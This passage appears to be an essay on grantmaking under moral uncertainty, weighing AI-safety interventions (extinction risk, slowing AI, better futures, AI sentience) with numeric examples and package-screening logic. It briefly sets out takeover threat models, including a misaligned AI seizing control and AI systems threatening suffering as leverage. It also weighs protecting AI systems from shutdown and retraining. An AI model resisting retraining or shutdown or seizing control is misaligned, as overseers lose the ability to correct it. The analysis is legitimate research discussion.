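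They also don't prove that returns are now low. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving expect to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, but report that many critical gaps remain because nobody has sent them good applications. Filling those gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than ordinary grantmaking. If the staff are right, good projects exist or could exist, but money alone isn't enough to get them started.

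The value given up also depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving reports that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funder, partly because outside donors can support organizations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making this claim, which appears in an appeal for new donors. But if it is roughly right, two funders applying the same screen could lose very different amounts. Suppose Good Ventures' next grant to work like C were worth 20 on the favoured view. An outside donor's grant might then be worth 40 to 100. By choosing R instead, the outside donor would give up 35 to 95 on that view, while Good Ventures would give up 15.

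The estimate also depends on when the money is given. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new donations, but its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that a grant today is worth more than one in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. A funder who leaves C to later donors could therefore lose some value even if those donors eventually arrive.

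### Which inputs matter most

HM Treasury asks officials to test how much their results depend on each uncertain assumption. In the running example, changing one input at a time gives these results.

| Change | Loss in expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 84 |
| C's value on the favoured view falls from 100 to 50 | 39 |
| Credence in the favoured view falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 73 |
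| R's value on the favoured view doubles to 10 | 79.5 |
| C's harm on the objecting view doubles to −20 | 83 |
| *k* rises to 10 | 70.5 |
| *k* rises to 100 | 0 |

When *k* is near 1, the size of the loss depends mostly on how much good C does on the favoured view, after allowing for diminishing returns and other funders, and little on the size of the harm. But whether there is any loss at all depends mostly on *k*, because *k* could be wrong by a factor of thousands, as in Harry's case, while a credence can't go above 1.

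C's value on the favoured view may also be too high. HM Treasury warns that project appraisers tend to overestimate benefits, and requires them to correct for this. Halving the favoured view's values for both C and R would reduce the loss on that view from 95 to 47.5. The +100 also includes the chance that C backfires. It could be the average of a 25% chance of +500, a 65% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of −250. If the chance of backfiring were 20% and the chance of no effect 55%, the average would fall to 75.

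The funder might also consider paying for research into which moral view is correct. MacAskill and colleagues calculate what such research could be worth to a foundation deciding whether to give $10 million to malaria prevention or to campaigns for cage-free eggs. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. The foundation's leader has 1% credence that better conditions for hens matter, but if they do, the campaigns would be worth the equivalent of 3.8 million years of healthy human life. Learning for certain whether they matter would therefore be worth 1% of the 3.7-million-year difference, or 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity.

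Less reliable research is worth less. If the weight of philosophical argument points to the right answer 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about 23,000 healthy years. At 75%, it is worth about 3,000. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because the leader would choose the malaria grant whatever the philosophers concluded.

The same method applies to C and R. At *k* = 1, a funder who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would choose C without any research, so learning for certain which view is correct would be worth 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. A funder who applies the screen would choose R, but would have a 90% chance of learning that they can drop the objecting view and switch to C, so the same information would be worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 to them.

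## What is at stake in four contested AI interventions

Researchers have published some estimates of how much good contested AI interventions do according to the views that favour them. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of that good a robust substitute would keep, so a funder has to judge that from how each intervention works.

### Lowering the risk of human extinction from AI

Most AI safety work aims to stop AI systems from taking control away from people. Alignment researchers try to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Other teams look for dangerous abilities in new systems, or try to prevent people from using AI to design biological weapons.

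The total view gains most, but how much it gains depends on what counts as extinction. In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, spent a week debating whether it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists the posts they wrote. As part of the debate, Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, between five guests and any forum user who wanted to join.

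Commenters' estimates of the chance of extinction this century differed widely. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI development, thought that without one there was about a 90% chance of a misaligned superintelligence wiping out the biosphere. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-author of *Moral Uncertainty*, estimated 1% to 5%. Another commenter thought the chance was much less than 1%.

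The estimates differed partly because people defined extinction differently. The organizers took "our" extinction to mean the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. If AI systems killed every human but survived themselves, the commenter with the lowest estimate would not call that extinction, but Colbourn would, because he doubted that AI successors would matter morally. MacAskill estimated the chance of passing a point of no return, for example if humans and most other mammals died out and no species capable of technology ever evolved again.

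If AI systems replaced humanity and had good lives, the loss on the total view would be much smaller than if they had no experiences. A funder who accepts the total view therefore can't assume that every human extinction destroys the same amount of value. The possible loss is still enormous. MacAskill estimated that a civilization from Earth could affect about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilization that used all those stars well could be about 10²² times as good as one that stayed in the solar system.

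The existing-people view also strongly favours preventing extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, as American policymakers do, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

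MacAskill used the same figure to argue that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. Tremlett and another forum user objected that government departments use this figure to choose between much smaller investments, and that it may mean little when everyone's life is at stake. Their objection makes the exact sums doubtful, but even a figure ten times lower would justify spending far more than a typical grant.

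The objection comes from suffering-focused views, because if humanity survives, it could settle space, and that could lead to more suffering. Suppose a quadrillion beings lived in space, and 99% of them lived very well while the rest suffered. Ten trillion beings would be suffering, more than a thousand times the number of people alive now.

This objection works only if extinction would leave space empty, as a pandemic that killed everyone might. An AI system that took over could settle space itself to get resources for its own goals. Since about 2018, people with suffering-focused views have argued that such a system could cause suffering on a huge scale. If it found sentient programs useful as workers, it would have no reason to prevent their suffering. It might run detailed simulations of evolution that contained suffering animals, or fight other AI systems that used threats to create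 suffering as leverage. A system that cared about suffering would accept slower or less efficient methods to avoid causing it. On this reasoning, alignment work reduces suffering even though it also helps humanity survive.

Alignment that almost succeeds could be worse than alignment that fails completely. An AI system with the goal of making paperclips might create few minds of any kind. One with the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible, but with a faulty definition of happiness, might create vast numbers of miserable ones. If a system shared human values, its rivals could also threaten to harm what humans value. Even if alignment worked perfectly, the people controlling the system could be cruel, or indifferent to beings unlike themselves.

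How serious this worry is depends on what would happen without alignment research. If AI systems would otherwise end up with more or less random goals, research that brings them partway towards human values could make the worst outcomes more likely. But developers already try to make their systems do what people want, so the systems might end up with roughly human goals anyway. In that case, more research would mostly turn near misses into successes.

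Even with these dangers taken into account, the suffering-focused case for alignment is that work done without special care is roughly neutral or slightly positive, and that work designed to avoid the worst failures is strongly positive. If that is right, most alignment research passes the screen or comes close, and applying the screen here loses little expected value.

Projects that prevent an extinction with no AI survivors are the most likely to fail the screen. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic may be the main way in which intelligent life from Earth could end. Preventing people from using AI to create such a pandemic would keep space settlement possible without making the settlers any kinder. But the same precautions would also prevent smaller disasters. If one killed most people but not all, the survivors would probably rebuild,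 perhaps with worse values and more hostile governments, and settle space anyway. So this work could pass too, depending on how often it prevented a partial collapse instead of a complete one.

The nearest robust substitute is alignment research aimed at the worst failures. This includes making AI systems accept correction, so that people have time to notice mistakes, building systems with limited tasks before anyone tries to give one a full set of human values, and preventing destructive conflict between AI systems. Much of this work would also lower the risk of extinction, so the substitute could keep most of the value on the total view. If an extinction grant worth 100 on that view had a robust substitute worth 80, the screen would lose 20, compared with 94 if the only alternative were the safeguards grant worth 6.

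### Slowing frontier AI development

A government could slow AI development by limiting the computing power available for training, requiring safety tests before new systems are trained or released, or temporarily banning some research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

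A successful delay is most valuable on the total view. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a common argument for delay and then disputes it. The argument's first step is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress would only bring a good future slightly closer. The second is that delaying AI lowers the risk of catastrophe.

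The first step goes back to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. If a good civilization could last a billion years, starting it a century late would reduce its value by one ten-millionth, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of losing everything by more than about 0.00001 percentage points. This threshold would be higher if AI successors could have good lives, because an AI takeover would then destroy less of the value.

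The second step is harder to defend. In the 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse. Development could move to less careful companies or countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into military programmes, with less public oversight. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people less time to adapt. A temporary pause could also become permanent. These are risks on the total view too, so even a funder who is sure of that view should subtract them from the value of a campaign for delay.

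On the existing-people view, the objection to delay is that people die while they wait. In online debates about AI, some writers attribute to this view the rule that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Bostrom's simplest model of timing gives a similar figure. The model uses the same figures for remaining life, 40 and 1,400 years, as the comparison between launching now and never launching. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year.

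With a year's delay, 2.5% of people lose their chance of a very long life, but that chance is worth less if the launch is likely to kill everyone anyway. If the risk of that is 20% without the delay, the delay has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to make up for this loss. At 50%, it has to lower the risk by about 1.2 points, and at 80%, by about 0.4.

The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year and less than a third of the model's rate. The model's rate is right on average over a lifetime, but most of the deaths would come later, as today's younger people grow old. At a death rate of 0.75%, a one-year delay from a starting risk of 20% breaks even if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. The one-percentage-point rule is therefore a reasonable rough guide,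 but the correct figure could easily be half or double that.

Longer delays are harder to justify on this view. If superintelligence were delayed from 2030 to 2040, about 22% of people would die before it arrived, according to Bostrom's model. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay would shorten life expectancy even if it removed the risk completely.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this is the wrong way to represent the interests of people alive today. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many also care about future generations, which the calculation leaves out. Haggstrom argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

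Bostrom considers some forms of risk aversion and finds that if each extra year of life matters less than the one before, the best delay is longer, though usually not by much. Haggstrom's point about preferences is more basic, because a version of the existing-people view that counts what people want, instead of how long they live, could support a long delay. The objection to delay is strongest on versions that count years of life and give extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, because they have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait.

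Suffering-focused views could support a delay if it gave governments and companies time to cooperate, since a race between hostile developers seems more likely to end in conflict between AI systems. They could oppose a delay that shifted development to militaries. There seems to be no published estimate of which effect is larger.

The nearest robust substitute is a short pause once a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone fully deploys it. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still be useful. Once they have the real system, they can test it, change it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then moving slowly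 to full deployment. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

An invented example shows how much of the value a short pause might keep. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if developers launch a system at once, 10% if they wait a year and 5% if they wait ten years. The table gives the life expectancy of people alive at the start, first with the death rate in Bostrom's model and then with today's rate.

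| Plan | Risk of extinction at launch | Life expectancy at a death rate of 2.5% a year | Life expectancy at a death rate of 0.75% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 20% | 1,120 years | 1,120 years |
| Wait one year | 10% | 1,230 years | 1,252 years |
| Wait ten years | 5% | 1,045 years | 1,244 years |

A one-year delay passes the screen at both death rates. It cuts the risk by 10 points, compared with 15 for a ten-year delay, so it keeps about two-thirds of the ten-year delay's value on the total view. The screen loses the remaining third only at the higher death rate, because the ten-year delay also passes at today's rate.

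The example favours short pauses because most of the safety progress comes in the first year. If the risk fell steadily from 20% to 5% over ten years, a one-year pause would cut it by only 1.5 points, a tenth of the total reduction. That would be too little to break even at the death rate in Bostrom's model, so the funder would have to find a different substitute.

A short pause may also be hard to arrange at the right moment. The leading company could stop while it was ahead of its rivals. This would need no new regulator and would end automatically when a competitor caught up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between competitors, possibly including the American and Chinese governments, with inspectors to check that the largest data centres were idle. A funder could pay now to prepare for such an agreement. This would keep some of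 the value of a campaign for delay, but only if governments or companies later used the preparations.

### Steering a surviving civilization towards much better futures

Humanity could survive and still waste most of its opportunities. A dictator might use AI to stay in power indefinitely, or people might settle other star systems under rules that a few companies wrote in a hurry. Work on better futures is meant to influence such outcomes, and includes research on who should control resources in space, what rights sentient AI systems should have, and how governments can avoid making permanent decisions too early.

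Forethought, the research organization where MacAskill works, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that this work deserves much more attention relative to preventing extinction. Part of the argument is that improving a surviving civilization could gain more value than preventing extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, the top of MacAskill's range, and a surviving civilization would achieve half of its potential value. Eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5% of all possible value. Making the surviving civilization as good as possible would gain 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, 19 times as much.

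On a total view where value grows in proportion to resources, survivors might achieve much less than half of the possible value. MacAskill explained in the symposium that they could use only a small share of the available resources, or use them badly. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of possible uses would produce close to the most value per unit. If so, a future that seems wonderful to the people in it could still miss almost everything this view counts as good.

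These figures describe the size of the problem, but a grant also has to make a lasting difference. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade over the centuries. The exception would be a lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilization becomes very hard to change. MacAskill thought a lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction. AI could enforce a set of institutions or keep rulers alive indefinitely, and settlers might be able to defend a star system against anyone who tried to change it. Mogensen had not thought about it much, but his first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, and neither of them offered a calculation.

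MacAskill's other reason for optimism was that almost nobody works on these questions. He was once sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but changed his mind after years of research and new organizations made the problem more manageable. He thought the same could happen with work on better futures. The comparison is encouraging, but it isn't an estimate of what the next grant would achieve.

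People who hold the existing-people view can object to this work because most of its benefits go to people who don't exist yet. MacAskill acknowledged that the best future might require sacrifices from people who are alive or powerful today. On the existing-people view, a grant that caused such sacrifices would do harm that its benefits to later generations would not make up for.

Some closely related views support improving the future instead. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, saw no value in bringing happy people into existence but wanted life to go well for anyone who would exist anyway. On this view, preventing extinction would save billions of people, while improving the future could help vastly more. St Jules therefore found the case for better futures stronger than the case for preventing extinction.

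MacAskill replied that almost anything we do changes who is born, so improving the distant future doesn't benefit any particular person. St Jules answered that, on some views, it is still better if a happier person is born instead of a less happy one, even though the birth of either doesn't count as good. A funder who gives credence to an existing-people view needs to decide whether that view includes this comparison, because the decision can determine whether the grant passes.

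People with suffering-focused views approve of efforts to make terrible futures less likely, but may object to efforts to fill as much of space as possible with happiness, because a larger civilization has more places where suffering could go unnoticed.

People also disagree about what would make the future better. Tyler John, a grantmaker and philosopher who took part in the symposium, described changing civilization's direction as a long-term power grab by people with a particular set of values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified. If he is even partly right, the more precisely a project specifies the ideal future, the more moral views will object to it.

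The nearest robust substitute avoids specifying one. It would try to prevent anyone from making irreversible choices for everybody else, keep different groups able to argue and change their minds, and remove sources of severe suffering from otherwise good futures. Most moral views give some reason to support this.

How much value the substitute keeps depends mainly on whether value has an upper limit. MacAskill described a future in which a very large population lives extremely well, free from war and environmental damage, but never leaves the solar system. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill found that hard to believe, because it would make this future, even if guaranteed, worse than a gamble with near-certain extinction and a slightly better than one in 10²² chance of an ideal civilization across all the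 stars. If value has an upper limit, he thought the solar-system future was probably more than halfway to it.

A funder who accepts an upper limit of that kind could therefore apply the screen and lose less than half of the value, if the substitute is enough to bring about a future as good as the one MacAskill described. A funder who thinks that value is proportional to resources could lose nearly all of it, because open debate and the prevention of cruelty might never lead to the rare futures that are close to ideal on this view. They might lead to such a future if people would eventually choose it after time to reflect, but nobody seems to have estimated how likely that is.

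The loss would be smaller if the two kinds of work were hard to separate. jackva, a forum user who criticized the 2025 debate, argued that few interventions predictably advance one without the other. Good AI governance, for example, could both prevent extinction and make a dictatorship less likely. Another post from *Existential Choices Debate Week* suggests that some activities might improve the future more than they increase the chance of survival. The screen matters most for those activities, because a funder who rejects them can't get the same benefits by supporting ordinary safety work.

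### Protecting AI systems that may be sentient

An AI system is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Nobody knows whether current systems can, or how to tell whether later ones can. Work on AI sentience includes research on its signs, rules about how companies may treat their systems, and campaigns for legal rights. Stronger proposals would restrict creating systems that might suffer, or protect existing ones from deletion and forced retraining.

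The gain is probably largest on suffering-focused views. Developers can copy AI systems cheaply, so even a small chance that they suffer could matter a great deal. If ten million copies of a system run all the time and there is a 1% chance that such systems suffer, the expected number of suffering copies is 100,000. Whether they suffer is a factual question, so this calculation stays within a single moral view and doesn't require an exchange rate between views.

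The gain may also be large on the total view. The organizers of the 2025 debate thought that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish. But the total view could count against rules that stopped companies from creating AI systems with good lives, or that made dangerous systems harder to control.

The clearest objection to legal protections for AI systems comes from an existing-people view that counts only humans. Safety researchers deliberately put AI systems in misleading situations to see how they behave, and they retrain or shut down systems that seem dangerous. A law that protected AI systems from this treatment could put people at risk. At the rate Jones uses, a rule that raised everyone's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points would do harm worth $10,000 per person. Because this view gives no weight to AI welfare,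 nothing would offset that harm.

Counting only people who already exist doesn't by itself rule out concern for AI systems. If a system that exists today can suffer, its welfare could count in the same way as a human's under an existing-people view, though creating happy new systems would still carry no weight. A human-only view would rule out even a cheap protection for a system that was certainly sentient, if the protection did nothing for people.

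No one seems to have published an estimate of how much any particular protection is worth on each of these views. A credible one would have to account for the chance that a type of system is sentient, how good or bad its experiences are, how many copies will run, and how much the protection changes their treatment. The estimate of each could be wrong by a large factor.

The nearest robust substitute is research on AI sentience, combined with cheap, reversible protections. For example, companies could store retired systems instead of deleting them, and avoid the training methods that seem most likely to cause suffering when another method works equally well. This programme is justified on a human-only view if the research also helps people understand and control AI systems, or if it prevents a serious mistake such as granting rights to systems that feel nothing. If it does neither, even this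 modest programme will fail the screen, because it costs money without benefiting humans.

Conventional safety work might be another substitute. In 2026, a forum user quoted in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* asked whether people who hope AI will go well for all sentient beings should work on that directly or support conventional AI safety. Conventional work could be enough if a future that goes well for humans also goes well for other sentient beings. The treatment of farm animals is a reason to doubt that it would, since many people live comfortably in societies that cause animals great suffering.

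How much value the substitute keeps depends on when most of the suffering would happen. MacAskill named digital rights as an area where decisions made today could affect a later lock-in. If today's rules matter mainly because they influence that lock-in, research and low-cost precedents could keep much of the value. If millions of systems are already suffering, research would come too late for most of them, and the screen would rule out stronger protections that could help sooner. Little is known about which systems are sentient, so research is probably among the most useful things to fund now, even without the screen. The present loss may therefore be fairly small, but it would grow if the evidence of sentience became stronger.

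### Ordering the interventions by likely loss

The table below orders the interventions by the share of the favoured view's value that the screen is likely to remove, largest first. The order is a judgement because few estimates exist. A smaller share can be a larger amount. On the total view, losing 1% of the value of preventing extinction could matter more than losing all the value of a minor project. The shares also don't show how the loss from leaving AI systems unprotected compares with the other losses, because it is measured on a suffering-focused view and the others are measured on the total view.

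| Intervention | View that gains most | View that may object | Nearest robust substitute | Likely share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards much better futures | Total view | Existing-people and suffering-focused views | Preventing irreversible choices and removing severe suffering | Less than half if value has a low upper limit; nearly all if it grows in proportion to resources |
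| Slowing frontier AI development | Total view | Existing-people view | A short pause just before full deployment | About a third in the ten-year example; more if safety progress is steady, none if the long delay also passes |
| Protecting AI systems that may be sentient | Suffering-focused view | Existing-people view that counts only humans | Research on sentience and cheap, reversible protections | Probably small now; larger if many systems are already suffering |
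| Lowering the risk of extinction from AI | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Alignment research aimed at the worst failures | Little or none for most alignment work; possibly much more for preventing extinctions that leave no AI survivors |

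## Interventions that fail separately but pass together

In the examples so far, a funder who applied the screen lost value on the favoured view but gained some on the objecting view. But a funder who screens several grants one at a time can lose value on every view.

Suppose a funder finds two moral views credible and has money for two grants. Grants A and B are contested, and the funder can make each only once. Grant R is robust, and making it a second time would do as much good as the first. Each option is compared with leaving the money unspent.

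| Grant | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +10 |
| R | +2 | +2 |

A and B each fail the screen, so the funder pays for R twice, which is worth 4 on each view. Funding A and B together would have been worth 9 on each view, so the funder loses 5 on each view by screening the grants separately.

Each loss is in its own view's units, so we don't need an exchange rate between the views. If we multiplied all the second view's numbers by 1,000, the contested pair would be worth 9,000 on that view and the two robust grants 4,000, so the pair would still be better on both views. When a funder chooses between one contested grant and one robust grant, a defender of the screen can say that nobody knows how to compare the loss on one view with the gain on the other. That defence fails here because the robust grants are worse on both views.

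People sometimes solve this kind of problem in everyday life. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes Alex, who would love to fly from Boston to Paris for a holiday but worries about carbon emissions. Flying alone would harm the climate, and offsetting alone would cost Alex money. But flying and offsetting twice the flight's emissions would be better for both Alex and the climate than staying at home. Alex is torn between self-interest and morality rather than between two moral views, but the structure is the same.

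### Screening by package

The funder can avoid the loss by screening whole packages of grants. They list every combination the budget would cover, work out the total effect of each under each view, and keep those that are at least as good as the baseline under every view.

| Package | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +9 | +9 |
| A and R | +12 | +1 |
| B and R | +1 | +12 |
| R twice | +4 | +4 |

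All four packages pass. The funder can rule out funding R twice, because funding A and B together dominates it. None of the other three packages dominates another, so choosing among them requires an exchange rate or some further rule.

If the effects of grants add up, any set of grants that pass separately also passes as a package, so the funder loses no options by switching to screening by package. Any package that dominates a passing package also passes. So a funder who screens by package and then discards the dominated packages can't end up with a package that is worse on every view than another they could have afforded.

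Screening by package can also reduce the loss on the favoured view alone. In the earlier example, the contested grant is worth +100 on the favoured view and −10 on the objecting view, and a robust grant is worth +5 on both. With money for three grants, a funder who screens each grant separately makes three robust ones, worth 15 on each view. A funder who screens by package can make the contested grant and two robust ones, worth 110 on the favoured view and zero on the objecting view. This package passes, but if the objecting view is correct, the funder has spent the whole budget and done no net good. A funder who adopted the screen to be sure of doing some good on every view could require each package to achieve a minimum gain on every view.

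### Decisions made one after another

Package screening is simple when the funder decides on all the grants at once. It is harder when applications arrive one at a time.

A similar problem arises for people who can't put an exact probability on an event. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession, for example on whether it will rain tomorrow. The first bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. But suppose someone thinks the probability of rain could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. At 80%, the first bet loses $5 on average, and at 10%, the second loses $7.50. If this person takes a bet only when it looks favourable across the whole range, they refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5.

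Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities. Isaac Levi, whose theory of choice Elga criticizes, accepted that refusing both could be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with inexact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions.

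Elga later pointed out that one cautious rule avoids the problem: choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Someone who follows this rule and knows that both bets are coming can see that if they take the first, they will take the second too, because the two together guarantee $5. If they refuse the first, they will refuse the second and gain nothing, so they take both.

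A funder can look ahead in the same way by keeping a running total and comparing it with the original baseline. After funding A, the total is +10 and −1. Adding B brings it to +9 and +9, so the funder can accept B, and can fund A if they expect B to follow. If B never arrives, a grant to R would bring the total to +12 and +1. But if the funder resets the baseline after each grant, B fails because it is one point worse than the new baseline on the first view.

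The funder also has to decide which choices belong in the same package. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work against extinction. She is split evenly between two moral theories. Under total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but preventing extinction is much better than helping the homeless. Under a common-sense theory, killing one is much worse than letting two die, but helping the homeless is only slightly better than preventing extinction.

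Jenny can find a good compromise by considering both choices together, which is to let the two die and fund the work against extinction. She can easily miss it if she considers them separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any limit on how many choices she considers together, short of a plan for her whole life, seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are the plans she can decide on now. For a funder, that might mean plans covering all the grants in a funding round or a year's budget.

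### Rules that lead to a worse plan on every theory

The case that led Gustafsson to give up My Favourite Theory is an example of a related and more general result. In this case, a reader finds two theories equally credible and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them. Under My Favourite Theory, the reader plans to reject a compromise worth 4 on both theories for an option worth 5 on whichever theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. This plan is a mistake if the paper raises the reader's credence by less than 25 percentage points.

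To find the value of that plan on the first theory, we need the chance that the paper supports the first theory if that theory is correct. Before reading, the chance that the paper supports the theory and the theory is correct is ½ × (½ + ε). Dividing by the ½ credence in the theory gives ½ + ε. The expected value of always rejecting the compromise is therefore

(½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

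The calculation for the second theory gives the same result. Always accepting the compromise is worth 4 on both theories, which is more than 3 + 4ε whenever ε is below ¼. The reader knows before opening the paper that the plan is worse on both theories than always accepting the compromise. Gustafsson argues that an adequate rule for moral uncertainty should never lead to this.

The case also works if a coin toss, rather than what the paper says, determines the options. The compromise is worth 6 on both theories. The alternative is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the coin determines which. Following My Favourite Theory is then worth 5 + 3ε on each theory, whereas always choosing the compromise is worth 6, so the rule leads to the worse plan for any ε below one third.

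Gustafsson shows that the same thing happens under four other rules that avoid comparing value across theories:

- My Favourite Option: choose the option most likely to be right.
- The Borda Rule: score each option on each theory by how many alternatives are worse minus how many are better, then weight the scores by credence.
- Maximizing expected normalized value: rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same on each, then maximize expected value.
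- Variance Normalization: do the same, but equalize the variance of the options' values, which measures how spread out they are.

With only two options, these methods treat a one-point gap on one theory and a three-point gap on the other as equal, so the option that is better on the more credible theory wins, even if that theory is only slightly more credible.

Someone could avoid the problem by choosing a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. On each theory, the best plan is to reject the compromise only if the paper supports that theory, so neither theory favours rejecting it in both cases. Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan means ignoring new moral evidence, and sees no reason why a judgment made when planning should override later ones.

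MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate stays the same. Suppose ε is 10 percentage points and one unit of the second theory's value counts for *k* units of the first's. If the paper supports the first theory, rejecting the compromise gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3*k*, so it is better only when *k* is below 0.5. If the paper supports the second theory, rejecting the compromise is better only when *k* is above 2. No value of *k* meets both conditions, so a funder using MEC with a fixed rate will never reject the compromise in both situations, even if the rate was chosen arbitrarily.

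The argument also applies to robustness screens, which Gustafsson does not discuss. A funder who screens A and B separately follows a plan worth 4 on both views when another plan is worth 9 on both. This loss can occur even if the funder's credences never change. Under My Favourite Theory, it can't occur while the funder's favourite theory stays the same, because the funder always does what is best on that theory.

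### When contested interventions oppose each other

Other contested interventions are no better together than separately. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Procreation case, a donor is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong even if they would be happy. The donor can support a fertility charity that would lead to two more births, a contraception charity that would prevent two pregnancies, or a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. The table uses the values Kaczmarek and colleagues assign to giving away the whole sum.

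| Donation | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| All to fertility | +10 | −10 |
| All to contraception | −10 | +10 |
| Half to each of these | 0 | 0 |
| All to bed nets | +3 | +3 |

Only the bed nets pass when the donor screens the charities separately. Screening them as a package can't produce a result that is better than the bed nets alone on both views, because whatever the fertility and contraception charities gain on one view, they lose on the other.

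The donor could do worse by giving half the money to a total utilitarian adviser and half to an anti-natalist one. If the anti-natalist funds contraception, the overall value on the total utilitarian's view is 0 if the total utilitarian funds fertility and −3.5 if they fund bed nets. If the anti-natalist funds bed nets, the values are 6.5 and 3 respectively. The total utilitarian therefore does better by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist does, and the anti-natalist likewise does better by funding contraception. Together they achieve nothing, although both would have preferred to put all the money into bed nets. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma.

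Ord describes two colleagues in a similar position. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they agree to give it there instead. The agreement can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then value $1,000 for both sides as much as $500 for their own side alone. Both should therefore prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does with their own campaign.

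The screen can still lose value when interventions are opposed. In Procreation, choosing bed nets over the fertility charity loses 7 on total utilitarianism. At equal credences and an exchange rate of 1, bed nets are also the best choice under MEC, so the screen loses no expected choiceworthiness. If the donor had 90% credence in total utilitarianism, the fertility charity would be better at any exchange rate below about 4.8, and the screen would lose expected value. Even then, the donor would be worse off on only one view, whereas with A and B the screen makes the donor worse off on both.

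Many pairs of contested interventions fall between these two cases. Suppose A and B each do 10 units of good on one view and a varying amount of harm on the other.

| Harm done by each grant | A and B together, on each view | R twice, on each view | Loss on each view from screening A and B separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Screening grants separately loses a lot of expected value when contested interventions affect different things, because the harm each does according to the view that favors the other is likely to be a small side effect. It loses little when they directly oppose each other, because funding one undoes the work of the other. A funder can tell the two cases apart by asking how much of each intervention's benefit would remain if they funded both.

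### Preventing pandemics and restricting AI systems that might suffer

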